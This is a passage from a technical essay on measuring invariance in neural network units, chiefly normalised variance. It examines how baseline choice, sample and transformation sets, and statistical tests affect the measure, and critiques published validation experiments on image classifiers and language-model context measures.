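| NV | 0 | 0.058 | 1.125 | 16 | 0/0, set to 1 | 0/0, set to 1 |
| Firing-rate ratio | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score of Cooper and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 1 | excluded | 1 | excluded |
| Selectivity for category (Madan and colleagues) | 1 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.14 | undefined | undefined |
| Similarity ratio | no fixed limit | 1.34 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.00 | undefined |
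| Correlation with the original (average) | 1 | 0.96 | −0.25 | 1 | undefined | undefined |
| ICC, simplest version | 1 | 0.94 | −0.5 | −0.37 | undefined | undefined |
| ANOVA, F | 0 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 48 | undefined | undefined |
| Normalised distance, absolute differences | 0 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 4 | undefined | undefined |

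## Which samples and transformations should the baseline use?

All of these measures use a table of a unit's responses, with samples as rows and transformations as columns. The choice of samples and transformations can change the unit's score as much as the choice of formula can.

### Dogs and cars

Here are invented activations for a unit that distinguishes dogs from cars:

| Sample | Original | Rotated left | Rotated right |
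|---|---|---|---|
| First dog | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Second dog | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| First car | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Second car | 1 | 0 | 2 |

TV is 1 both with all four samples and with only the cars. With all four samples, SV is 22.2 and NV is 0.045, so the unit looks strongly invariant. With only the cars, SV falls to 1.33 and NV rises to 0.75, even though the unit is the same. It shows sample homogeneity on cars because that dataset lacks the difference the unit detects.

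A more consistent detector would score even worse on cars. If the unit always output 9 for a dog and 1 for a car, its NV would be 0 on the full dataset. On cars alone, TV and SV would both be 0, so its NV would be 1 under the rule Quiroga and colleagues adopted for that case, the same as a dead unit's.

The firing-rate ratio also depends on the dataset. Goodfellow and colleagues drew their random inputs from synthetic gratings in one test and from patches of the test videos in the other, so the same unit had a different firing threshold in each. This is one reason not to compare their convolutional network's first-layer score of 68.7 for shifted gratings with its 15.2 for videos of sideways movement.

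### NV class by class

In 2019, Quiroga and colleagues measured how much this matters in trained networks. They computed NV separately on the samples of each class and averaged the results, and they call this the stratified version of NV. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The table shows the networks they trained on randomly rotated images. SimpleConv is a small convolutional network, AllConvolutional has no fully connected layers, and VGG16 and ResNet are deeper image classifiers.

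| Dataset | Network | NV, all classes together | NV, class by class | Share of SV between classes (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SimpleConv | 0.59 | 0.92 | 36% |
| MNIST | AllConvolutional | 0.47 | 0.77 | 39% |
| MNIST | ResNet | 0.70 | 0.97 | 28% |
| MNIST | VGG16 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 30% |
| CIFAR10 | SimpleConv | 0.34 | 0.37 | 8% |
| CIFAR10 | AllConvolutional | 0.44 | 0.51 | 14% |
| CIFAR10 | ResNet | 0.54 | 0.59 | 8% |
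| CIFAR10 | VGG16 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 7% |

The last column doesn't come from the paper. If the classes are equally large, splitting the samples by class leaves the average TV unchanged, so any rise in NV must come from a smaller SV. The share of SV that comes from differences between classes is then roughly

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{NV}}{\mathrm{NV}_{\text{class by class}}}.$$

This is only an estimate, because the published values average the ratios of many units.

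Differences between classes made up about a third of the baseline on MNIST and about a tenth on CIFAR10, where nearly all the rest came from differences between images of the same class. This is plausible because two handwritten 7s look much alike, while two photographs of cars can differ in colour, viewpoint and background. The CIFAR10 networks were also much less accurate (around 70%, compared with 99% on MNIST), so their units may have separated the classes less well.

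For ResNet and VGG16 on MNIST, the class-by-class value is 0.97, so within a class, rotating a digit changed the average unit about as much as swapping it for another example of the same digit. This needn't be a failure, because a network that only classifies digits doesn't need to distinguish between two 7s, and good training could shrink the variance from both rotation and swapping.

Removing class differences from SV raises NV for any unit that responds to class, so the higher values don't establish Quiroga and colleagues' conclusion that networks learn a different invariance for each class. NV rises similarly even in the networks they trained without rotated images, from 0.68–0.80 to 0.96–1.1 on MNIST.

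The output layer gives better evidence for their conclusion. In the networks trained on rotated digits, the output for each digit tended to have its lowest NV on images of that digit, except the output for 1, which had a high NV on every class. But these networks were about 99% accurate, so most outputs must have been close to 0 or 1 for every image in a class. Both variances are then tiny, and a few difficult images could determine the ratio. The pattern wasn't clear on CIFAR10.

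The 2019 paper is inconsistent about this relationship. Quiroga and colleagues first write that the class-by-class values are higher, which agrees with their tables, and explain that SV is lower within a class. Later they write that the class-by-class values are lower in every layer. The second statement is probably a slip, because they present it as confirming the first.

A within-class baseline makes sense when the differences that matter are within a class, for example in a network that has to tell one face from another. It can also provide a scale for measuring distances. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a method for generating images that differ as much as possible while still strongly activating a chosen unit. It divides the distances between these images by the average distance between photographs of the same category in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.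 A distance of 1 then means that two generated images differ as much as two typical photographs from the same category.

### Transformed images that no longer resemble the data

The border unit from the section on normalised variance outputs 0 for three original digits, and 2, 5 and 3 once shifting or enlarging them brings ink into its view. Its NV depends heavily on how many of the transformations do this. If 3 of 25 transformations bring ink into view, each giving the same outputs of 2, 5 and 3, then TV is 1.39, SV is 0.28 and NV is 5.0. If the set instead consists of the original and 24 enlargements that all bring ink into view, TV is 0.51, SV is 2.24 and NV is 0.23. The unit now seems approximately invariant, although it doesn't respond to any difference between the images the network was trained on.

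Transformations can also add things to an image that have nothing to do with the object. Shrinking an image, for example, leaves space around it that has to be filled. Quiroga and colleagues filled it with reflections of the image instead of a constant colour, to keep the distribution of pixels as close as possible to the original. They shrank images by up to half but enlarged them by a factor of at most 1.25, because further enlargement tends to push important parts of the object out of the frame.

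Rotating a square image by 45 degrees leaves its corners empty. Kvinge and colleagues covered every image, including the unrotated ones, with a circular mask so that the corners were the same at every angle. Rotating by anything other than a multiple of 90 degrees also slightly alters the picture inside the circle, because the software has to estimate new pixel values from neighbouring ones. Kvinge and colleagues suspect that the effects of this estimation build up from layer to layer and explain why even networks with rotation built in became less equivariant with depth. Repeating a measurement with only 90-degree rotations, which need no estimation, would show how much of a unit's TV comes from the estimation.

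Samples can also come from a different distribution than the training data. Kvinge and colleagues trained networks on rotated MNIST digits and measured their rotation invariance on other images, including noisy digits, digits with inverted brightness, characters from many alphabets and greyscale CIFAR10 photographs. Their measure for the features just before the classifier works much like NV. They compute the average distance from each rotated version's features to the mean for that sample, then divide by the average distance between different samples. They took the second average over the unfamiliar images rather than the original digits because they were considering a user who applies the frozen network to a new task on those images.

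The choice matters when a network hardly responds to unfamiliar images. For example, suppose a unit has an SV of 10 on digits, while on photographs its SV and TV are both 0.1. Dividing the TV for photographs by the SV for digits gives 0.01, which looks like excellent invariance, but dividing it by the SV for photographs gives 1.

In the same experiment, Kvinge and colleagues also compared the networks' final outputs for rotated images, using a measure of the difference between probability distributions with no baseline. On this measure, untrained networks with random weights were far more invariant than trained networks, even those with rotation built in. On the features before the classifier, where the measure has a baseline, the untrained networks were clearly the least invariant. Kvinge and colleagues suspect that an untrained network's output is stable because it is insensitive to its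 input, and they warn that apparent invariance on images far from the training data may have the same cause.

Training can also produce this kind of insensitivity. Moskalev and colleagues found that networks sometimes become invariant to a particular group of transformations by becoming less sensitive to every change in the input. They call this spectral decay. If a unit's TV and SV fall together, its NV stays about the same, as it should.

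### The range of transformations

TV also depends on the range of the transformations. Suppose a unit's activation for sample i at angle θ is sᵢ + cos θ, where sᵢ has a variance of 1 across samples. Over a full turn, cos θ has a variance of 0.5, so NV is 0.5. Between −15 and 15 degrees, cos θ stays between 0.97 and 1 and has a variance of 0.0001, so NV falls to 0.0001 and the same unit looks nearly 5,000 times more invariant.

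The size of the difference depends on the angle at which the unit's response peaks. If the activation is sᵢ + sin θ, it changes fastest near the upright position, and NV is about 0.02 over the narrow range. But the two units have the same NV over a full turn. An NV for rotation is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports the angles tested.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the amount of transformation should correspond to how much the meaning of the input changes, and give "all rotations of less than 15 degrees" as an example of a limited set. A limit like this suits digits, because a 6 turned upside down is a 9, and a good detector of 6s should change its output. Kvinge and colleagues rotated digits in steps of 45 degrees and avoided this problem by leaving out the 9s. A full turn is more appropriate for pictures taken from above, such as the ship images in another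 of their experiments, because they have no natural upright position.

The name of a transformation set can also be misleading. The "scaling" set that Quiroga and colleagues used applies each of eight factors to the height alone, the width alone, and both together. Two-thirds of the scaled images are therefore stretched or squashed, so a high NV may reflect a response to changed proportions rather than to size.

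### Samples that are already rotated, and samples that look the same when rotated

If a dataset already contains objects at random orientations, every column of the response table contains a mixture of orientations. The variation due to orientation then contributes to SV as well as TV. With many samples and many evenly spaced rotations over a full turn, and the same notation as in the section on normalised variance,

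$$\mathrm{NV} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tau) + I}{\mathrm{Var}(s) + \mathrm{Var}(\tau) + I}.$$

The transformation effect now appears in the denominator too, so NV can't rise noticeably above 1, however strongly a unit responds to rotation. A unit like C, whose transformation effect has sixteen times the variance of its sample effect, has an NV of 16 on upright samples but 16/17, or about 0.94, on samples that are already rotated. The rule that anything below 1 is approximately invariant would then class it as invariant. The NV of a unit like A would hardly change, because its transformation effect is small.

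On such a dataset, a unit with a value close to 1 may therefore detect almost nothing but orientation. The solution is to turn the samples upright before filling the table, if their orientations are known, or to use a stricter limit than 1.

Symmetric samples cause the opposite problem, because the transformation hardly changes them. Quiroga and colleagues noticed that networks trained only on upright digits were slightly invariant on the digit 0, which they attribute to its rotational symmetry. A perfectly round 0 would give every unit a constant row, even in an untrained network. Handwritten 0s are usually oval, so a half turn changes them less than a quarter turn. The gratings in the 2009 tests have a similar symmetry, since their stripes run in the same direction after a half turn. Kvinge and colleagues note more generally that images with fine detail tend to change more when rotated,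 while an image of a single constant value doesn't change at all.

If a tenth of the samples are perfectly symmetric, TV is only about a tenth lower than it would be if those samples varied like the others. The effect is much larger when TV is computed class by class. A low NV on 0s may reflect the shape of the digit more than the network, so it shouldn't be compared with the NV on 7s.

### Transformed samples or originals only?

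NV averages the sample variance over every column, so most of its baseline comes from transformed samples. Kvinge and colleagues instead measure distances between samples as they appear in the dataset. For whole layers, *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) divides the average distance between two versions of the same object by a different baseline, the average distance between any two inputs, which may differ in object, transformation or both.

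The table below applies the same three choices to variances. The original samples are the first column of each unit's table, and the border unit is the version with one original and one shifted column.

| Variance that TV is divided by | A | B | C | Border unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over every column (NV) | 0.058 | 1.125 | 16 | 5.4 |
| Original column only | 0.061 | 3 | 16 | infinite |
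| All cells pooled | 0.077 | 1.33 | 1.25 | 1.48 |

Pooling hides how strongly the border unit depends on the transformation, as it did for C. In a large table the pooled ratio can't exceed 1, which is also true of the distance ratio in the 2024 paper. This limit is harmless for finding invariant layers, but it makes the least invariant ones hard to tell apart.

The choice between the first two rows is less clear. The original column shows how much a unit varies on the data the network normally receives, and it reveals that the border unit doesn't respond to that data at all. But chance affects a single column more. B's three columns have variances of 0.33, 1 and 1.33, and using only the first makes B look far worse than pure noise. Averaging over every column reduces the effect of chance, but it includes images the network may never encounter. I would keep NV as the main measure and report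 the variance of the original column next to it. If the two variances differ greatly, the transformed images probably need checking.

Normalising by the baseline can reverse a comparison between networks. When Kvinge and colleagues measured similarity by the angle between feature vectors, networks with rotation built in were more invariant than ordinary ones before normalisation and less invariant after it. One explanation they give is that the ordinary networks pushed different images further apart rather than bringing rotated copies of the same image closer together.

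### How many samples and transformations?

Quiroga and colleagues measured errors against a table of 2,304 samples by 2,304 transformations. The errors were at most 10.6% with 24 of each and 1.5% with 385 of each. Increasing either number always reduced the error.

These errors probably describe averages over whole layers, which is how the paper presents most of its results. A single unit's NV is less certain. If the sample effect accounts for most of a unit's SV and is roughly normally distributed, the standard error of SV, as a fraction of its value, is about

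$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n-1}}.$$

This is 29% for 24 samples, 7% for 385 and 3% for 2,304. Adding transformations barely helps, because the same samples appear in every column.

Detecting rare responses takes many more samples. If a unit responds to one image in 1,000, there is a 68% chance that 385 random samples include no such image, and the unit would then look dead. With 2,304 samples, the chance is still 10%.

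Kvinge and colleagues measured the effect of rotation using 50 samples with eight rotations each, and found that using more samples didn't change the results substantially. They used 200 samples for the baseline. Using more samples for the baseline is sensible because the baseline depends on differences between samples, whereas each sample provides its own estimate of the effect of rotation.

A bootstrap gives an error bar for a particular unit. It draws n rows at random from the unit's response table, allowing repeats, computes NV, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is an approximate 95% confidence interval. The bootstrap must draw whole rows because the cells in a row belong to the same sample. It therefore requires storing the table, which takes 100 kilobytes for a unit with 1,000 samples and 25 transformations, or 2.5 gigabytes for all 25,098 units of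 the small network described earlier.

*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports bootstrap intervals for differences in invariance between representations, along with a sign-flip test. In its usual form, this test takes the difference for each image, flips the signs at random and checks how often the average is as large as the real one. The paper gives p = 0.0005 with 2,000 random flips, the smallest value the test can produce with that number, so none of the random averages was as large as the real one. Neither method can detect a badly chosen dataset. If the dataset contained enough cars, the interval for the dog-and-car unit would be narrow but centred on the wrong value for dogs.

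### Choosing both sets

The samples should include the differences the unit might detect, in roughly the proportions expected in use. For an image classifier, this usually means including all the classes. Test images are the safer default, though Quiroga and colleagues got the same results from training and test images on MNIST and CIFAR10. About 400 samples are enough for layer averages, but claims about single units need a few thousand samples and an error bar.

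The transformations should stop where the correct answer would change or where the images no longer look like anything the network will receive. Printing a few dozen of the most extreme images is a good way to check this. About 25 transformations are usually enough for a smooth change, but 25 evenly spaced rotations over a full turn are 14.4 degrees apart and could miss a unit that responds only within a few degrees of one orientation. A list of angles from 0 to 360 degrees should include only one of those two endpoints, so that the original image isn't counted twice.

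Before measuring any hidden units, a researcher can fill a response table for each input pixel and combine the tables as if the image were a feature map. The resulting NV measures how much the transformations change the images, compared with swapping one image for another. If this input NV is 0.05, because the rotations are small or the objects are round, an NV of 0.05 in a later layer is no evidence that the network has learned to ignore rotation.

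## Does normalised variance detect invariance that is known to be there?

Nobody knows in advance how invariant a hidden unit is, so there are no correct answers to check NV against. Quiroga and colleagues dealt with this by controlling what the networks were trained on. A network trained only on upright images does badly on rotated ones, while a network trained on randomly rotated images recovers most of the lost accuracy. The second network must have become more invariant somewhere, so a good measure should give it lower values.

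This argument is strongest for the output layer, because Kvinge and colleagues proved that a network's output can be invariant even when neither its early part nor its late part is. If NV falls in a hidden layer, it has probably detected something, but if not, the measure may have missed the invariance or the layer may have none.

### Four architectures, with and without rotated images

In 2019, Quiroga and colleagues trained SimpleConv, AllConvolutional, ResNet and VGG16 on MNIST and CIFAR10. For each architecture and dataset, they trained one network on images rotated by random angles over a full turn, and another on only the original images. All the MNIST networks were about 99% accurate. On CIFAR10, the networks trained without rotation reached 65% to 75% accuracy, and those trained with it did about 6% worse. The table shows each network's average NV for rotation, measured on test images.

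| Dataset | Network | Trained with rotation | Trained without rotation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SimpleConv | 0.59 | 0.80 | 26% |
| MNIST | AllConvolutional | 0.47 | 0.68 | 31% |
| MNIST | ResNet | 0.70 | 0.74 | 5% |
| MNIST | VGG16 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 12% |
| CIFAR10 | SimpleConv | 0.34 | 0.65 | 48% |
| CIFAR10 | AllConvolutional | 0.44 | 0.73 | 40% |
| CIFAR10 | ResNet | 0.54 | 0.82 | 34% |
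| CIFAR10 | VGG16 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 24% |

NV is lower for the network trained with rotation in all eight pairs. If training on rotated images made no difference, each pair would be equally likely to go either way, and all eight would agree with the prediction about once in 256 times. (The pairs share datasets and so aren't fully independent, but chance is still a poor explanation.)

The individual differences are less certain because there is only one network of each kind. The gap of 0.04 for ResNet on MNIST could easily be due to chance. Quiroga and colleagues suggest that larger networks have more complex representations and may capture finer detail. I think averaging over layers is at least as important. In that ResNet, rotation training lowers NV noticeably only after layer 35. If NV stays the same in nine-tenths of a network's layers and falls by 0.4 in the rest, the average falls by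 only 0.04.

The networks trained with rotation also trained for about twice as many epochs (passes through the training images). This probably doesn't explain the result, because in the group's later experiments NV changed little after the first epoch or two. It is harder to tell whether TV fell or SV rose, since either would lower NV. The published averages contain only the ratio, so they don't show whether the networks learned to ignore rotation or to separate different images more widely.

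### Which layers change

In the networks trained without rotation, NV rose almost steadily from the first layer to the last. Quiroga and colleagues think the effects of an unfamiliar rotation accumulate through the network. On MNIST, training with rotation changed this pattern only in the last layers. On CIFAR10, it made NV low in the early layers, higher in the middle and low again at the end.

They took the low values in the early layers as a challenge to the common advice to design networks with equivariance near the input and invariance near the output. But the low NV in an early layer may come from the photographs themselves. Suppose a pixel's value is the overall brightness of its image plus a local pattern, each with a variance of 1. Rotating the image changes only the pattern, so TV is 1. Choosing another image changes both, so SV is 2. The pixel therefore has an NV of 0.5 before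 the network processes it.

Photographs vary much more in overall brightness and colour than white digits on a black background do. This could also explain why all four architectures had a lower NV on CIFAR10 than on MNIST when trained with rotation, although only SimpleConv and VGG16 did when trained without rotation. The input NV from the previous section would test this explanation.

### Training on more and more transformations

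The 2023 paper has a more demanding test. Quiroga and colleagues trained copies of SimpleConv on increasingly complex sets of transformations, starting with the identity alone, and then measured every copy with the most complex set. They did this separately for rotation, scaling and translation. The most complex translation set had 24 shifts, by 5%, 10% or 15% of the image in various directions. If NV works, it should fall step by step as the set of transformations used in training grows.

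It did. Most of the fall was in the fully connected layers near the output, with an occasional smaller change in the last convolutional layers. That fits the evidence from Kvinge and colleagues that ordinary networks become invariant mainly in their final layers. A graded response is also harder to explain by some accidental difference between two networks, although the copies with larger transformation sets again trained for longer. Quiroga and colleagues multiplied the number of epochs by log m, where m is the number of transformations. (Taken literally, this gives the copy with only the identity no training at all, because log 1 is 0, so they must have made an exception.)

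The test doesn't show that dividing by SV was necessary. Each comparison was between the same layers of the same architecture on the same dataset, where differences in scale matter least, so TV alone might have fallen in the same way.

The case for SV comes partly from another experiment in the paper, which measured TV and SV separately in networks trained and tested on the same transformations. Within a layer, the two variances had similar magnitudes. Both were much larger in the fully connected layers than in the convolutional ones, and much larger on CIFAR10 than on MNIST, but varied only mildly with the type of transformation. The paper attributes the low values on MNIST to the uniform background of the digits. Comparing TV alone across the two datasets would therefore make the MNIST networks look far more invariant, when much of the difference came from the scale of the activations.

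Neither experiment included units known to be insensitive. SimpleConv uses ELU, so it probably had few strictly dead units. The evidence that NV handles insensitive units comes from the arithmetic of the ratio and from Kvinge and colleagues' finding that untrained networks looked the most invariant without a baseline and the least invariant with one.

### Thirty copies of the same network

To test whether NV stays consistent when a network is retrained, Quiroga and colleagues trained 30 copies of SimpleConv from different random weights for each dataset and type of transformation. The average NV of each layer varied very little between copies. They compared layers rather than units because a unit in one copy generally has no counterpart in another.

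They also compared the copies with a k-sample Anderson-Darling test, which checks whether several sets of numbers could have come from the same distribution. Each set held the NVs of one copy's units in a given layer. They report that only a few p-values exceeded 0.1%. They take this as a sign of stability because, they write, a higher p-value indicates that the distributions differ.

That is the wrong way round. According to the documentation for SciPy, a scientific software library, the null hypothesis is that all the sets come from the same population, so a low p-value is evidence against that. If nearly all the p-values were 0.1% or less, the test found differences between the 30 copies in nearly every layer. The 0.1% figure may come from SciPy's standard version of the test, which never reports a lower p-value, though Quiroga and colleagues may have used other software.

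The copies can still be similar in practice, because the test measures how detectable a difference is, not its size. Suppose two layers have 1,000 units each, with average NVs of 0.50 and 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.1 within each layer. The difference of 0.02 is more than four times its standard error, so an ordinary test of the means would firmly reject equality, even though the difference is too small to matter in practice. The small spread of the layer averages is therefore good evidence of stability for SimpleConv, and I would ignore the p-values.

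### Untrained networks

Quiroga and colleagues also measured 30 untrained networks with random weights. Each layer's NV was again nearly the same across networks. A characteristic pattern of NV across layers can therefore exist before a network has learned anything. The pattern probably comes partly from the statistics of the images and partly from the design of the network, since pooling neighbouring responses gives even a random network some tolerance to small shifts.

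The paper contradicts itself on how this pattern compares with that of a trained network. It first describes the structure after training as different from the structure with random weights, but later calls the distributions before and after training "quite similar". Each description seems to fit some of the layers. Quiroga and colleagues measured NV at intervals throughout training. It changed only slightly in the early convolutional layers and more in the later convolutional and fully connected layers, where it mostly fell. Nearly all of the change happened in the first one or two epochs.

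The abstract of an earlier article, *Invariance and Same-Equivariance Measures for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Quiroga, 2021), reports that the distribution of invariance across layers depends only on the network's design and "not on the training process". The stability of the 30 copies supports this if "training process" means the random starting weights. But the 2023 experiments show that the distribution also depends on the dataset, the type of transformation and the transformations used in training.

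If an early layer has an average NV of 0.3 both before and after training, the trained value correctly measures invariance but isn't evidence of learning. An untrained copy of the network is an easy control, and several copies with different random weights would show how much the average differs by chance.

### Did NV beat the firing-rate ratio?

The firing-rate ratio failed the test with growing transformation sets when Quiroga and colleagues ran it. The ratio didn't rise with the amount of transformation in training, and it often indicated that the networks trained with transformations were less invariant. They conclude that NV is more sensitive than earlier measures, but they had changed the ratio in ways that could explain its failure.

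Goodfellow and colleagues calculate the local firing rate, L, only from transformed versions of the inputs that activate the unit almost maximally. The formula in the 2023 paper instead averages over every sample in the dataset. With that change, the score becomes

$$\frac{\text{share of transformed inputs on which the unit fires}}{\text{share of original inputs on which the unit fires}}.$$

If a transformation doesn't change how often a unit fires overall, the score is 1, even if the unit fires on completely different samples afterwards. This pushes almost any unit's score towards 1, whether or not the unit is invariant.

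The four invented units show the effect. If each unit's threshold is halfway between its highest and second-highest activations for the original samples, A, B and C each fire on one original in three. A's threshold is 7.5, and A fires on three of its nine cells, so it scores 1. B's threshold is 5.5, and B fires on its three 6s, so it also scores 1. D scores 1 under the rule for constant units. C's threshold is 0.025, which seven of its nine cells exceed, so C gets the best score, 2.33, even though it responds most strongly to the transformation.

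This could explain why training with transformations seemed to reduce invariance. Units in a network trained only on original images may fire more often on unfamiliar transformed images, which raises their scores. Units in a network trained on both kinds of image should fire about equally often on each, and score close to 1.

The researchers also changed the threshold. To avoid storing every activation, they assumed that a unit's activations were normally distributed and set the threshold for the top 1% at 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. This changes the interpretation of the measure for units whose activations are far from normal, although the researchers write that the interpretation stays the same.

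An output unit that is 1 for a tenth of the images and 0 for the rest has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so its threshold is 0.80. It fires on 10% of images, so its score under the original definition of L can be at most 10 instead of 100. If the unit is 1 for a fifth of the images, its threshold rises to 1.13, so it never fires and its score is 0/0.

The condition printed in the paper sets the threshold so that the activation is at or below it 1% of the time, which would make the unit fire on 99% of inputs and cap every score at about 1.01. This is probably a misprint for the top 1%. The tmeasures library has a module for the Goodfellow measure, and its code should show which threshold and samples the software uses.

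The approximation wasn't needed to save memory. To find the top 1% of 10,000 activations, a program only has to keep the 100 or so highest values. For a network of 25,098 units, this takes about 10 megabytes, compared with a gigabyte for storing everything. One could therefore run the same test on the original ratio, with a percentile threshold and near-maximal inputs. Until someone does, the comparison shows only that NV does better than the altered version of the ratio.

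### Do activation functions always increase invariance?

Quiroga and colleagues also object that the firing-rate ratio shows less invariance in convolutional layers than in the ELU steps that follow them. Their reason is that functions such as ELU never increase variance. But if so, units should look more invariant after ELU, which is the pattern they describe. They presumably meant that the ratio showed more invariance before ELU than after it.

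The original ratio can't show a difference in either direction, because ELU is strictly increasing. It leaves a unit's activations in the same order, so a percentile threshold selects the same inputs before and after. The normal approximation does produce a difference. Suppose a unit's activations before ELU are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The approximate threshold makes the unit fire on 1% of inputs. ELU squeezes the negative activations together, which changes the mean and standard deviation, and the new threshold makes the unit fire on 2.3% of inputs. This alone lowers the unit's highest possible score from 100 to 43.

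The claim about variance has its own proof in an appendix. It covers ReLU, ELU and two variants of ReLU that let negative values through with a reduced slope. All of these functions leave positive values alone and replace a negative value x with something no lower than x. Writing f for the function and E for the mean, the proof argues that

$$E(f(x)^2) \le E(x^2) \quad\text{and}\quad E(f(x)) \ge E(x).$$

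Variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. The first inequality makes the mean of the squares smaller, and the proof rests on the assumption that the second inequality makes the square of the mean larger.

That step fails when the mean is negative. For example, the values −4 and 1 have a mean of −1.5. ReLU turns them into 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5. The mean has risen, as the second inequality requires, but its square has fallen from 2.25 to 0.25.

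The conclusion is still true for the usual functions, for a simpler reason. None of them ever moves two values further apart:

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le |x - y|.$$

Variance is half the average squared difference between pairs of values, so it can't rise if no pair moves apart. In the example, the difference shrinks from 5 to 1 and the variance from 12.5 to 0.5. But the argument holds only if the slope for negative values lies between −1 and 1, and the appendix requires only that it be less than 1. That would allow a slope of −5, which turns −1 and 0 into 5 and 0 and raises the variance 25-fold.

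Even the corrected proof doesn't settle what happens to NV. It applies to every row and every column of the response table, so neither TV nor SV can rise, but their ratio can go either way. Here are two invented units, each with two samples and two transformations, before and after ReLU:

| Unit | Before: first sample | Before: second sample | NV before | After: first sample | After: second sample | NV after |
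|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −10, −10 | 1, 3 | 0.014 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0.4 |
| Second | −1, −5 | 4, 4 | 0.15 | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 0 |

In the first unit, ReLU removes most of the difference between the samples but keeps the second sample's response to the transformation. In the second unit, ReLU removes the only response to the transformation and leaves a clear difference between the samples.

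Quiroga and colleagues observed the first pattern in their 2019 experiments. In SimpleConv, NV was always higher after an activation function than in the convolutional layer before it, and the other architectures showed the same tendency less clearly. The better conclusion is that we can't infer from the appendix how a normalised measure should behave, since treating a measure as suspect for showing less invariance after an activation function would make NV suspect too.

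### Why ANOVA rejected almost every unit

The yes-or-no measure based on ANOVA labelled nearly all units as not invariant, even in networks trained on the transformations, so it couldn't detect any effect of training. Quiroga and colleagues describe it as very sensitive to violations of invariance.

The paper gives the significance setting as 0.99, which could mean an error rate or a confidence level. Either way, after the Bonferroni correction for the 25,098 units of a small network, a test with 25 transformations rejects a unit if its F is above roughly 3. F grows in proportion to the number of samples, so with all 10,000 test images it exceeds 3 when the variance of the column means is only 0.03% of SV.

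Few real units could stay below that limit. The most invariant network in the 2019 experiments had an average NV of 0.34. Suppose a unit with that NV gets 99% of its TV from responses to rotation that differ from sample to sample and cancel out in the column means, and only 1% from a shift common to all samples. The common shift then has a variance of 0.34% of SV, so F is 34 and the test rejects the unit by a wide margin.

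### Use by other researchers

Quiroga and his colleagues designed NV and ran both sets of validation experiments. Searches for the papers, the software and Quiroga's thesis found no replication by another group and no independent use of NV in 2025 or 2026, though such work could exist under another name. The software has few users. A May 2026 copy of PyPI Stats' *tmeasures* page shows 39 downloads in a month, and Ecosyste.ms' *transformational_measures_experiments* page lists no stars and one fork (a copy made by another user) for the code behind the experiments.

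The closest thing to outside support is Kvinge and colleagues' result for untrained networks, which they obtained with a similar ratio of distances. The result supports the general idea of dividing by the variation between samples, but their measure compares whole layers, so it doesn't check NV's values for single units.

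## How is the baseline drawn in language models?

Text has no counterpart to rotation, so researchers test whether a unit in a language model responds to meaning rather than wording by paraphrasing a text, translating it, or putting the same word into different sentences. They take the sample baseline from unrelated texts or words.

Changes to text fit the response table less neatly than image rotations do. Rotating by 90 degrees is the same operation for every image, so each column has a clear meaning. Translation works similarly, with one column per language. But the first paraphrase of one text doesn't correspond to the first paraphrase of another, so columns of paraphrases have no meaning. Researchers therefore usually compare pairs of versions of the same text with pairs of unrelated texts.

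### The same word in different sentences

A token's hidden state in a given layer is a vector. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured how much a word's vector depends on the sentence around it in three early language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. For example, the word "dog" appeared in one sentence about a dog running on a road and in another about a dog with bacon on its back.

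The measure uses cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If a word w has the vectors v₁, …, vₙ in n sentences, its self-similarity is the average over all pairs:

$$\mathrm{SelfSim}(w) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j}\sum_{k \neq j}\cos(v_j, v_k).$$

A value close to 1 looks like invariance to context, but it can also arise because all the vectors in a layer point in similar directions. In GPT-2, two random words had an average cosine similarity of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and nearly 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted a baseline B, the average similarity of randomly chosen words from different contexts in the same layer:

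$$\mathrm{SelfSim}^*(w) = \mathrm{SelfSim}(w) - B.$$

A self-similarity of 0.95 means that context hardly matters if the baseline B is 0, but if B is 0.99, it means that a word's vectors differ more from one another than the vectors of random words do.

Ethayarajh used the same baseline to test whether words in one sentence resemble each other, by averaging the cosine between each word's vector and the mean vector of the sentence. In GPT-2, the result was about equal to B in most layers. Without the baseline, a value of 0.6 or more would suggest that being in the same sentence makes words' vectors more similar. In BERT and ELMo, the result was more than 0.20 above B in all but one layer, but this comparison is flawed because B measures similarity between pairs of words, while the score compares each word with a mean that includes it. If ten vectors of equal length all have a similarity of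 0.3 to one another, each has a similarity of 0.61 to their mean, so ten random words would score 0.31 above the baseline. The GPT-2 result still holds because this flaw can only raise the score.

### Subtracting or dividing

Subtraction also has a problem, because a unit with a large constant value can shrink the adjusted score. Suppose "dog" has the vectors (10, 2, 1) and (10, 1, 2) in two sentences, and "tax" has (10, −2, −1) and (10, −1, −2). Each word's self-similarity is 0.990, and the average similarity between the two words is 0.910, so the adjusted score is only 0.08. If we delete the first unit, which is always 10 and carries no information, self-similarity falls to 0.8 and the average similarity between the words falls to −0.9, so the score rises to 1.7.

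The constant unit raises every similarity, which subtraction corrects. It also squeezes the similarities together, which subtraction doesn't correct. The adjusted score can't exceed 1 − B, so in the last layer of GPT-2, even a word with exactly the same vector in every sentence would score close to 0. Ethayarajh interprets a score of 0 as the greatest possible dependence on context and concludes that this layer almost reaches it. At least part of that conclusion follows from the formula. (Dividing one similarity by the other, as Eberle and colleagues did for images, has a similar weakness, since both approach 1.)

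A ratio of differences works better:

$$\frac{1 - \mathrm{SelfSim}(w)}{1 - B}.$$

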